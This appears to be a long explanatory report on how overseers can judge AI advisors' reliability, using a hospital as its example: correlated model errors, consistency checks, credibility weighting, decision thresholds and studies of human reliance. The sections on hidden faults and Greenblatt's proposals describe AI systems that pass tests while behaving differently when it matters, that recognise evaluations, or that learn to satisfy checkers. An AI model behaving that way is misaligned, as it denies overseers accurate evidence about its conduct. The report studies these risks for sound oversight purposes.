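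Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study in which 175 people each forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health. How close people were to the consensus correlated at 0.66 with their accuracy on the same events. The researchers then split the events into a group of five and a group of six, in all 462 possible ways, and used closeness on one group to predict accuracy on the other. The average correlation fell to 0.44. On the scale used earlier for forecasters, someone using closeness to pick the better of two people would be right 65% of the time instead of 73%. In the Good Judgment Project's data, the correlation fell less, from 0.69 to the 0.60 given earlier.

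The researchers could calculate both figures only because it soon became clear whether the events had happened. Nobody has a comparable figure for questions about 2050, on which the crowd has had no feedback either. An overseer with an uncheckable question therefore cannot assume that the higher figure applies, although she would like it to, since she wants to know about accuracy on that very question.

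Scoring advisors by their closeness to the consensus also penalises those who know better than the crowd. If the consensus is 30% and the true probability is 60%, an advisor that says 60% gets a penalty of 0.09, while one that copies the crowd gets none. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that closeness to the consensus is slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than good ones, and that it may miss accurate people with unusual views.

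Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one language model's answers as the answer key for other models. Models less accurate than the one that produced the key scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct, while more accurate models scored too low. Similarly, if an AI system understood hospital strategy better than human experts, scoring it by how far its answers were from theirs would hide its better understanding.

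### When models agree with each other

Averaging people's answers works largely because some of their mistakes cancel out, but language models' mistakes cancel less. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

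Observable traits help predict which models will share mistakes. In the larger dataset, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Models of similar size also shared more errors. Across these two datasets and a third, in which 20 models rated job applicants, the features that Kim and colleagues measured explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in shared error. But those features included the models' accuracy, which nobody can know without scoring answers, so the traits alone must explain less.

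Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. This makes it harder for an overseer to find several good advisors that fail in different ways. Choosing advisors from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will differ. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

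Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much evidence such agreement provides. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the ground truth. If the average correlation between the models' errors is r, then k models are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. In Kohli's main test r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2. However many models joined the panel, they could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

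When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may just be readings that differ from most people's. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel's accuracy fell from 91% to 63% when any model dissented. Reasoning step by step before answering made the models' errors more alike.

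*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found almost the same limit. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. The panel outperformed each of its members, whereas Kohli's was hardly better than its best single model.

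Suppose the hospital asks three models whether a claim about the ward closure is true. Each accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, like experts X and Y in the earlier example. If the models' errors were independent, three acceptances would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 9³, or 729, and raise a probability of 50% to 99.9%.

Now suppose that on 39% of claims the models all give the same answer for the same reason, and that on the other 61% they judge independently. This gives their errors the correlation that Kohli found. All three will accept a false claim with probability

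0.39 × 0.1 + 0.61 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.040,

and a true one with probability

0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.796.

The three acceptances therefore multiply the odds by only about 20, and the probability rises from 50% to 95.3%. Two acceptances would already have raised it to 94.9%, so the third model was hardly worth asking. (The hospital also has to borrow the 90%, the 10% and the 39% from questions that somebody could check.)

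An obvious remedy is to choose models from different families, but the benefit may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the rate is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the models' error rates, p₁ and p₂, are both 10% and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.39, the two models accept the same false claim 4.5% of the time. Lowering r by 0.10 reduces this to 3.6%, but halving both error rates instead reduces it to 2.1%.

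Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights and estimated each model's verdicts from its internal activity in two ways. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family. An overseer who adds a second model should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to who built it.

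Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, Ding found correlations of only 0.20 to 0.59 between how often a model's answers agreed and whether the majority answer was right. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (89% agreement against 82%) but was right slightly less often (48% against 52%).

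### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose the advisor says there is a 40% chance the larger hospital will cut its maternity beds within ten years, a 50% chance that local women will face dangerous delays if it does, and a 30% chance of both. The last figure should be 40% × 50%, or 20%. At least one of the three must be wrong, and the hospital can discover this today instead of in ten years. The check doesn't show which figure is wrong, and it would have found nothing if the advisor had said 20%.

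*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned ten such rules into tests. It measured the size of a contradiction by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, then compared these contradictions with the Brier scores of forecasters built on eight models, all now old.

The rule in the ward example was the most informative. Forecasters that broke it more badly had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Error rates on the MMLU test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with those scores. The rule's correlations are impressive for a test that needs no outcomes, but there were few forecasters, and part of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

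Other rules were less useful. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Violations correlated with worse forecasts on the website questions (0.60) but with better ones on the news questions (−0.36). An advisor that answers 50% to every question satisfies this rule, even though its answers are uninformative. It fails the rule in the ward example because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%, which may be why that rule was a better guide.

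Consistency might stop being a useful sign once developers aim for it. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy one or two rules at a time. The forecasts broke those rules less, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent with the other rules. People who have not been trained to be coherent show a similar link between coherence and accuracy. In the study of 11 events, scores on an 18-item coherence test correlated with accuracy at 0.50.

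Contradictions can also prove that two models share an error. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of asking whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and, separately, whether it is smaller. A model that says yes to both is wrong once, and an overseer can know this without doing the arithmetic. If two models each answer yes to both questions in 6 of 100 such pairs, they share at least 6 errors. If they also answer both questions wrongly in 4 other pairs, the overseer can't detect those errors this way because the answers don't contradict each other.

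In practice, much of the shared error went undetected. On three of the tests, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. Gorbett and colleagues add that a model trained to answer paired questions consistently will rarely contradict itself, however often it is wrong.

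An overseer can use the same method on ethical advice. If the advisor says that age should not decide who gets the scarce drug, and then picks the younger of two otherwise identical patients, it has broken its own principle. But the method would not catch an advisor that always favoured the richer patient, because its advice would be consistent.

### Decisions from the past

The hospital could instead ask about a decision whose results are already known. It might give the model the records of another hospital that closed a maternity ward in 2005, ask what would happen over the next ten years, and compare the answer with what happened.

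As with any backtest, there is a risk that the answer is already in the model's training data. Removing the hospital's name and the date would stop the model from recalling that particular closure, but not from using what it learned from twenty years of articles about which closures went badly. It could then do well by repeating lessons that nobody had drawn in 2005, while the hospital needs to know how well the model performs when nobody has drawn the relevant lessons yet.

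Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues point out that such tests are hard to run without clear information about a model's training data, which outsiders rarely have. They add that there may be no suitable past results for testing new types of question. In 2019, for example, a forecaster would have had few past results for testing predictions about a pandemic.

Ryan Greenblatt suggests some ways round this in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A developer could filter a field's results out of a model's training data, or train the model only on text written before the results were found, and see whether it rediscovers them. Testers could also use unpublished research, such as work Greenblatt mentions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

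A model trained only on old text is a different advisor from the one the hospital wants to use, and probably a weaker one. Unpublished research is scarce, and it no longer provides a clean test once it enters training data. Even a clean test of a past decision shows only the results of the option that was chosen. If the hospital that closed its ward in 2005 did badly, it might have done worse by keeping the ward open, so an advisor that recommended closure was not necessarily wrong.

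### Neighbouring questions that have answers

The remaining approach is to test the advisor on similar questions whose answers can be checked. Good strategic advice requires noticing what matters, weighing conflicting evidence and being honest about uncertainty. A model that does these things well on checkable questions ought to do them fairly well on the others.

Greenblatt applies this idea where the stakes are much higher than in a maternity ward. He asks how people could hand over to AI systems nearly all the work of making later AI systems safe, including decisions about strategy. He thinks a hurried handover would be extremely risky and gaining more time would be much better. But if there is no more time, he thinks a hurried handover is probably the best option, provided the AI systems are only slightly more capable than the job requires.

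One of his proposed tests uses a field that people know well. Physicists have worked on string theory for decades, so they could judge whether an AI system that had never seen their results was making sensible progress. Another test is forecasting, as long as nobody has trained the system to forecast. The system would get plenty of resources and have to work out for itself how to forecast well, which requires some of the same abilities as strategy.

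Greenblatt also wants to measure how performance changes as the work gets harder to check. Suppose experts find that 95% of a system's answers are sound when checking takes an hour, 90% when it takes ten hours and 85% when it takes a hundred. If the trend continues, 80% would be sound when checking takes a thousand hours, or about half a year of work. Developers could also deliberately train one version with hasty checking, then mark its work carefully. If it does much worse than a version trained with better checking, the system has probably learned to satisfy the checkers, and its advice may be bad wherever they can't see the mistakes.

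He acknowledges that in philosophy and similar fields, even far more effort doesn't produce highly accurate answers, so the people marking the tests may be wrong. A developer who keeps whatever the markers like could end up with a system that imitates human judgment, including its mistakes. Checking a project that would take people several years could itself take years. Most of his discussion assumes that developers have separately ruled out systems that deliberately deceive their testers. Even then, he expects the tests to be good enough to guide improvements but not to give a high level of assurance. If strategy were the only thing nobody could test, he would have people keep making strategic decisions for a while and accept the delay.

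The outlook is more hopeful when AI is compared with the people who give such advice now. A consultant who recommends closing wards has probably never had a forecast scored, and might well refuse to be tested. An AI system can't refuse, so it could be given thousands of forecasting questions, have its research and calculations checked, and gradually earn trust on larger questions as its results on the checkable ones accumulated. Progress in programming is somewhat encouraging, because models have improved at writing clear, well-organised code even though no automatic test fully captures those qualities.

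This is a good argument for preferring a tested AI system to an untested consultant, but not for believing either of them about 2050. Skill often carries over poorly even between tasks that people can check, as the predictions from hospital records showed. Researchers can measure that loss only when both tasks can be checked. There is also reason to expect a larger loss on questions with no available answer, because developers can't reward a model in training for getting them right, only for giving an answer that somebody liked.

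The hospital can still make part of the advice checkable. If the advisor recommends closing the ward, the hospital can ask it to predict how many women will live more than an hour from the new ward, how many midwives will resign in the first six months, and how many babies will be born on the way. The hospital could then start by moving only planned births. If the advisor predicted five resignations and there are thirty, the hospital will learn this while it can still reopen the beds. Even with these predictions, the board will have to decide for itself how much extra travel is worth accepting in return for safer specialist care, and defend its decision.

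## Combining traits and track record in one estimate

For flagged prescriptions, unlike the ward closure, the hospital has both kinds of evidence. It knows what sort of model each advisor is, and it has scored answers from each. At the start, it had no figure for how often similar models are right. Suppose it now learns that, on prescriptions like its own, large new models like A are right 85% of the time on average and small old ones like B 65%. It can then work out how far each advisor's own record should move the estimate for that advisor from the average for similar models.

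### Treating traits as answers already seen

Models like A won't all be 85% accurate; some might be 75% accurate and others 93%. A *beta distribution*, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, can describe this spread with two numbers, a mean m and a strength k, which is higher when the models are more similar in accuracy. Knowing that an advisor belongs to the class is then equivalent to seeing it answer k questions and get a share m of them right.

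Let k be 20 for both classes. The hospital starts A with 17 right answers and 3 wrong ones, then adds the real record of 19 and 1. That makes 36 right out of 40, or 90%. B starts with 13 right and 7 wrong, and its real record brings it to 553 out of 620, or 89.2%. For an advisor with x right answers out of n, the estimate is

(km + x) / (k + n) = Z × (x/n) + (1 − Z) × m, where Z = n / (n + k).

Z is the *credibility weight*, the share of the estimate that comes from the advisor's own record. The record and the class count equally when the advisor has answered k questions.

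| | Advisor A | Advisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Own record | 95% (19 of 20) | 90% (540 of 600) |
| Average of similar models | 85% | 65% |
| Credibility weight | 50% | 97% |
| Estimate | 90% | 89.2% |
| 95% range | 79% to 97% | 87% to 92% |
| Estimate if the class averages are swapped | 80% | 89.8% |

A's five-point lead has shrunk to less than one point, and A has about a 61% chance of being the better advisor. But A also has a 14% chance of having a true accuracy below 85%, compared with about 0.1% for B, so a hospital that mainly wants to avoid a bad advisor should prefer B.

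If the hospital had swapped the class averages, correcting them would change A's estimate by ten points and B's by about 0.6. A's estimate depends heavily on the average for large new models, while the average for small old models hardly affects B's because B has answered 600 questions. The hospital should therefore use its next checks on A. If A got 76 of another 80 questions right, its estimate would rise to 93.3%, and if it got 68 right, it would fall to 86.7%. The same results for B would leave its estimate between 88.7% and 89.9%.

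### An insurer's formula

Insurers have a similar problem with a driver who has made no claims in two years. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes the usual solution, a weighted average of the driver's own losses and the rate for the driver's class. American actuaries were using such averages before anyone had fully justified them. In *Experience Rating and Credibility*, a report to a 1965 meeting of actuaries in Lucerne, Hans Bühlmann said the formula had done an excellent job and credited Arthur Bailey with the first attempt to prove it from more general principles.

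Bühlmann then gave a short derivation showing that, among all estimates that consist of a constant plus a multiple of the average record, the one with weight n/(n + k) has the smallest expected squared error, whatever the shape of the distributions. The hospital therefore needs the beta distribution to calculate the ranges in the table, but not to calculate the weight. Bühlmann also passed on a commercial argument for the estimate that the formula approximates: the premiums of customers with the same claims history should, as a group, cover their claims. For advisors, this means that the overseer's estimates should be calibrated, so that models with equally good records turn out, on average, to be as accurate as the overseer estimated.

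In Bühlmann's formula, k is the average variance of a single observation from one customer, divided by the variance of the true averages across customers. An answer that is right with probability a has a variance of a(1 − a). If v is the variance of true accuracy among similar advisors, the ratio works out as

k = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

If similar advisors differ a lot, v is large and k is small, so knowing an advisor's class counts only as much as seeing a few of its answers. The table shows how much this matters for A, keeping its class average at 85%.

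| Standard deviation of true accuracy among models like A | k | Weight on A's 20 answers | Estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 141 | 12% | 86% |
| 7.8 points | 20 | 50% | 90% |
| 15 points | 5 | 81% | 93% |

To estimate the spread in true accuracy, the hospital has to subtract the effect of luck from the spread in measured scores. Suppose it scores ten models like A on 100 prescriptions each, and the scores average 85% with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Variances subtract, so the variance of true accuracy is about 8.5² − 3.5², or 60, which gives a standard deviation of 7.7 points and a k of about 20. With only ten prescriptions per model, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. The measured spread could easily be smaller than that, and the subtraction would then give an impossible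 negative variance. According to the textbook chapter, the method is unusable in that case. Actuaries sometimes choose k by judgment instead, using a low value if they want the estimate to respond quickly and a high one if they want it to stay steady.

### Choosing the class

Advisor A belongs to many classes, such as large models, recent models and its developer's models. A narrower class gives fewer cases to learn from, but its members usually vary less, so the class average carries as much weight as a larger number of A's own answers.

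Knowing only a model's size may help less than one would expect. *AI Cartography* (2026) linked about 40% of the variation in a large set of benchmark scores to model size, including effects of size that differed across the data. If grouping models by size removed 40% of the variance in their accuracy on prescriptions, a k of 12 would rise to about 21. The first estimate would then carry the weight of nine more answers, and the pharmacists could mark that many in a day.

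*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted missing test scores for 84 models from the scores of the others. Predictions were better when the data included a model whose scores closely tracked the target's and models released at about the same time. The paper also tested evidence from the same provider, but does not list it among the five factors that affect how predictable a model is. The hospital might therefore do better to compare A with recent models that have had similar results than with all of its developer's models.

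After an update, the system most similar to the new version is the previous one. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which sets out a Bayesian way to score language models, allows assessors to reuse earlier evidence when they can justify it. How much that evidence should count depends on how much updates change accuracy. If they typically move it by four points in either direction, B's old record of 600 answers is worth about 54 answers from the new version. Counting it as 54 is far better than starting again from the class average of 65%, but the hospital would be badly overconfident if it counted all 600.

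The class can also consist of the advisor's own answers to other questions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a beta distribution in this way to estimate a model's reliability in each part of a field. B was right for 32 of 40 children. If the hospital starts from B's overall 90%, again with k = 20, its estimate for children is 50 out of 60, or 83%, which draws on both the more precise overall figure and the more relevant figure for children. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends such partial pooling because it gives steadier estimates than either merging all the groups or treating each separately, especially when some groups have much less data.

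Borrowing results from other questions helps only if those questions are similar. In *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025) estimated how well panels of language models judged answers when very few of those judgments had been scored. Results on health and law questions greatly improved the estimate for questions about common misconceptions. But results on dialogues and summaries did not improve the estimate for a question-answering task. They did not worsen it either, because the method gives little weight to questions with dissimilar wording. A hospital would need a better measure of similarity than wording, since a child's prescription can read almost exactly like an adult's.

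### Six hundred answers may be worth two hundred

The formula counts every answer as separate evidence. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, warns that invoices from one supplier are not necessarily independent observations, and neither are prescriptions from one doctor. The formula that showed how many independent models a panel is equivalent to also works for answers. With ten prescriptions per doctor and a correlation of 0.2 between errors on the same doctor's prescriptions, B's 600 answers count as 214 independent ones and A's 20 count as seven. B's estimate falls to 87.9% and A's to 87.6%, which puts B narrowly ahead. Bühlmann noted that his derivation could easily drop the assumption of independence if the actuary replaced the term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

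Repeated answers to one question are an extreme case. When Qu and colleagues put questions to panels of 11 judges running on GPT-4 or a Llama model, either nearly all the judges tended to be right on a question or nearly all tended to be wrong. Asking A about each of its 20 prescriptions five times would produce 100 answers, but not much more evidence about its accuracy on new prescriptions than asking once.

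A mismatch between the scored questions and the next one does more lasting damage. Suppose B's accuracy on a new ward typically differs by five points, in either direction, from its accuracy on the cases behind its record. If w is the variance this adds, and s is the average variance of a single answer, the weight on the record becomes

v / (v + w + s/n).

For B, v is 0.0108, w is 0.0025 and s is 0.217, so the weight falls from 97% to 79% and the estimate falls to 84.8%. More answers from the old cases shrink only the last term, so even an unlimited number would raise the weight only to 81% and B's estimate to 85.3%. The same mismatch lowers A's estimate only to 89.1%, because A starts from a much higher class average. Clustered answers therefore favour B slightly, while a mismatch favours A by more than four points. Neither the original 90% nor the 89.2% is reliable enough to decide the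 choice on its own.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found a mismatch of this kind in tests of AI agents. The variation tied to particular combinations of model and scaffolding on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.55, and the variation in how well models suited particular benchmarks was about the same, at 0.52, though both estimates are rough. If v and w were equal at the hospital, the record could never receive more than half the weight, however many prescriptions the pharmacists marked. To give it more weight, they would have to mark answers from the new ward.

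### A fault that the test cannot reach

The test button on many smoke alarms sounds the siren without exposing the sensor to smoke. Pressing it a thousand times gives good evidence about whether the siren works, but none about whether the sensor detects smoke.

An advisor might have a fault like this. Suppose 2% of systems like A would answer test questions well but fail when it matters, and that in tests they score exactly like the other 98%. Let L be the probability of the test results the hospital has seen. L is the same for both kinds, so by Bayes' rule the probability that A is one of the faulty 2% is

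0.02 × L / (0.02 × L + 0.98 × L) = 0.02.

L cancels whether the record contains 20 correct answers or 20 million. The result would be quite different if the faulty systems did even slightly worse in tests. If they were right 90% of the time and the others 95%, a record of 171 correct answers out of 180 would cut the 2% to 0.1%.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) generalises the argument in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If two hypotheses about a system predict the same test data, no rule based only on those data can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model that complied when the prompt explicitly indicated a test but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. This proves that such systems are possible but doesn't show that they are common. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests still find faults and put limits on behaviour in the conditions they cover.

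The invented 2% could be much too high or too low. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that leading models can often recognise when they are being tested, and an AAP press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), says some can change their behaviour accordingly. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another in which recognising a test and acting on it were separate abilities.

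Only evidence that is more likely from one kind of system than from the other can move the 2%. It might come from how the developer trained the system, from its conduct in real use, or from its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public weights and found that all of them represented tests and ordinary use differently inside, although this alone doesn't make a model faulty. Imagine an inspection that flags 80% of the faulty systems and 10% of the sound ones. If A passes, the probability that it is faulty falls to

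0.02 × 0.2 / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.9),

or about 0.45%. If the inspection flags A, the probability rises to 14%. One rather poor inspection would therefore do what no number of further test questions could.

### How accurate is accurate enough

An estimate of 90% is not good or bad until the hospital knows what mistakes cost. Let W be the cost of accepting a wrong answer, R the cost of rejecting a right one, and p the probability that the answer is right. Accepting costs (1 − p)W on average and rejecting costs pR, so the hospital should accept when

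p > W / (W + R).

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the threshold probability of disease as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). If treatment does nine times as much good to the sick as harm to the healthy, it is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 10%. In a survey of 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, fewer chose treatment as the threshold rose. But they had been told the rule beforehand, and a model that also included regret and intuition fitted their choices better than the formula.

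If acting on a wrong answer costs $200, as earlier, and rejecting a right one costs $50, the hospital should accept answers that are more than 200/250, or 80%, likely to be right. Both advisors exceed that threshold. If the hospital can also check an answer, it has two thresholds, as *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) showed for diagnostic tests. With a perfect check that costs $10, it should reject answers below 10/50, or 20%, accept those above 95%, as before, and check everything in between. An answer from A, at 90%, costs $20 on average to accept, $45 to reject and $10 to check. B's figures are almost the same, so the hospital should check both advisors' answers, and which advisor is slightly better doesn't matter here.

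If a check cost $25, the upper threshold would fall to 87.5%, and the hospital should accept answers from either advisor unchecked. At that price the choice of class matters, because with the class averages swapped, A's estimate would be 80% and its answers would need checking again. The width of A's range doesn't affect a decision about one prescription, because the average cost depends only on p. It matters more if the hospital has to commit to a decision for a year.

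Checks are rarely perfect. If a share r of answers is still wrong after review, and a check costs c, Lonkar's rule is to review an answer only when

p < 1 − r − c/W.

If a check costs $10 and reviewers leave 2% of answers wrong, the upper threshold falls from 95% to 93%. If they leave 6% wrong, it falls to 89%, and the hospital should accept both advisors' answers unchecked, even though neither advisor has improved.

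The time a check takes can therefore matter as much as the advisor's accuracy. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that an AI tool is worth using even with full review when checking is much faster than doing the work, as in copying fields from a form, but not when checking takes nearly as long as deciding. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer could check a draft with nine lookups at three minutes each, and a missed error meant ten hours of lost time. Checking everything was worthwhile when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error. In almost every review, the AI checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the break-even point.

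The 2% chance of a hidden fault needs its own calculation because its cost can't be counted per prescription. Suppose a faulty system would eventually cost the hospital $1 million, and going back to pharmacists alone would cost $50,000. Without an inspection, the expected loss from using A is $20,000. With one, the hospital has a 0.4% chance of using a faulty system that passed, an expected loss of $4,000, and an 11.4% chance of having to give A up, an expected loss of $5,700. These total $9,700, so the inspection is worth up to about $10,300 to the hospital. More test questions would not reduce the $20,000 expected loss.

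## How people respond to an AI advisor's record and appearance

The hospital's estimates and thresholds help patients only if its pharmacists act on them. A pharmacist may know that Advisor A is right about 90% of the time, but she also sees its fluent writing and may remember its embarrassing mistake last week. Researchers have tested how such things influence people, usually by giving them advice of known quality and recording when they follow it.

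### Advisors that were right always, half the time or never

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people respond to an advisor's history. Participants first answered 30 tricky two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. For example, they had to say which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

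In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. In the first four conversations, a helpful advisor always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant's original answer so the researchers could measure how often people changed their answers.

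Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows how often people switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's original answer to the final question | Feedback | Helpful advisor | Unhelpful advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | no | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right (experiment 3) | yes | 67% | 21% |
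| Confident and right (experiment 3) | no | 38% | 48% |

The mixed advisor appeared only in the first two of these experiments, where it persuaded 80% of people who got feedback and 88% of those who didn't. In experiment 3, participants had been about 95% sure of a correct answer, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Participants who got feedback relied on the helpful advisor much more than on the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the unhelpful advisor did slightly better, but chance could easily explain that difference.

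Whether the 61% in experiment 1 was foolish depends on what those participants expected before they saw the advisor fail four times in a row. Someone who started with the hospital's expectation for models like A (85%, weighted as if it came from 20 answers) would still expect the advisor to be right 71% of the time (17 out of 24) after four straight errors. But under that expectation, four straight errors would happen only about once in 600 times, so the errors are also a reason to doubt the expectation.

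People's opinions of the advisor changed more than their behaviour did. Participants in experiment 1 rated the unhelpful advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its final answer. In experiment 2, people who never saw a correct answer estimated that the unhelpful advisor had made more mistakes than the helpful one, but they followed both equally often. Lee and See described this gap between trust and reliance. Because of it, a hospital can't find out whether its pharmacists over-rely on a model by asking them how much they trust it.

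The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants, and gave everyone feedback. The advisors were either helpful or mixed. Over all the conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with the human's 65% of the time. A good record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped the humans. In the final conversation, the helpful GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people and the mixed one 55%, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisors. One possible reason is that the humans often explained right answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended the truth, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

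In the first conversation, before it had any record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it when they see errors, rather than building it up as they see successes.

The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, and the fourth used adults recruited online but had no group without feedback. Participants had only five short conversations in a single sitting and earned no money for being right. The unhelpful advisor was also deliberately deceptive. When a real model gets a prescription wrong, the error is usually unintentional, and its reasoning may show signs of doubt that a deliberate deceiver would hide. The result applies best to a pharmacist who is new to a model and rarely hears how its advice turned out.

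### Judging a model by whether it agrees

Even without feedback, people can compare an advisor's answers with their own. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If the user is right with probability u and the advisor with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

ua + (1 − u)(1 − a).

A pharmacist who is right 90% of the time would agree with a 95% accurate advisor on 86% of cases and with a 60% accurate one on 58%, so she could judge an advisor fairly well by how often they agreed. But if she were right only half the time, she would agree with every advisor half the time.

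Participants in Jones and colleagues' study answered 49% of the original questions correctly, and even the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time. The researchers had also arranged for every advisor to agree with the participant on two of the first four questions and disagree on the other two. This may be why people without feedback treated the helpful and unhelpful advisors alike.

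Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use a model's agreement with them as a substitute for its accuracy. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were cases where most people felt confident and gave the same answer. Three models gave advice on these cases. All three were exactly 70% accurate, but they agreed with the majority's answer on 40%, 70% and 100% of the cases, respectively. On ten more cases, where people felt unsure, all three models gave identical advice.

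People followed the advice on those ten cases more often if the model had agreed with them earlier, whether the advice was right or wrong. They also thought the agreeable model was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand.

The majority was right on 14 of the first 20 cases. The model that always agreed with it made the same six mistakes, so it could not have corrected any of them. The model that agreed least was right on those six cases and wrong on six others. It was the only model that could have corrected all of the majority's mistakes, provided that people could tell when to follow it, but people followed it least. A pharmacist who judges a model by how often it agrees with her will tend to prefer one that makes the same mistakes she does.

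In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases. People followed the more accurate model more often, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had a significant effect. Lu and Yin see a drawback in this shift, because agreement can carry information that an overall score leaves out. Relying on the score would still be an improvement for most overseers.

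### The accuracy people read and the accuracy they see

Users see a developer's test score before they have any experience with the model. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) used the same speed-dating task to study how the score and that experience interact. They gave 1,994 people the same predictions but told some that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier cases, and gave others no figure. After 20 cases, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of them.

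Before that feedback, people followed the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was 60% or 70% or when they saw no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the feedback, but only 1.4% after it. Paying people ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference, although the researchers warn that much higher stakes might.

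In two smaller experiments, the model's observed accuracy also varied. People relied more on models they had seen do well, whatever the stated accuracy. When the observed accuracy was only 55%, stating an accuracy of 90% rather than 60% no longer made a detectable difference, but stating 90% rather than 50% did.

People may have been wrong to give 20 cases so much weight. The stated accuracies came from a test of 500 cases. If those cases resembled the 20 new ones, the best estimates after feedback would have been about 90% for the model with a stated accuracy of 90% and 61% for the model with a stated accuracy of 60%, so the gap between them should hardly have narrowed. If the test cases were quite different, people would have been right to rely more on the cases they had seen. Participants knew only that the test was large, and had to guess how relevant it was.

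In an experiment on detecting deception, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people trusted a machine's predictions more when they were told its accuracy, even when the stated accuracy was only 50%. Explaining the accuracy as a frequency, such as being right five times out of ten, removed almost all of this effect.

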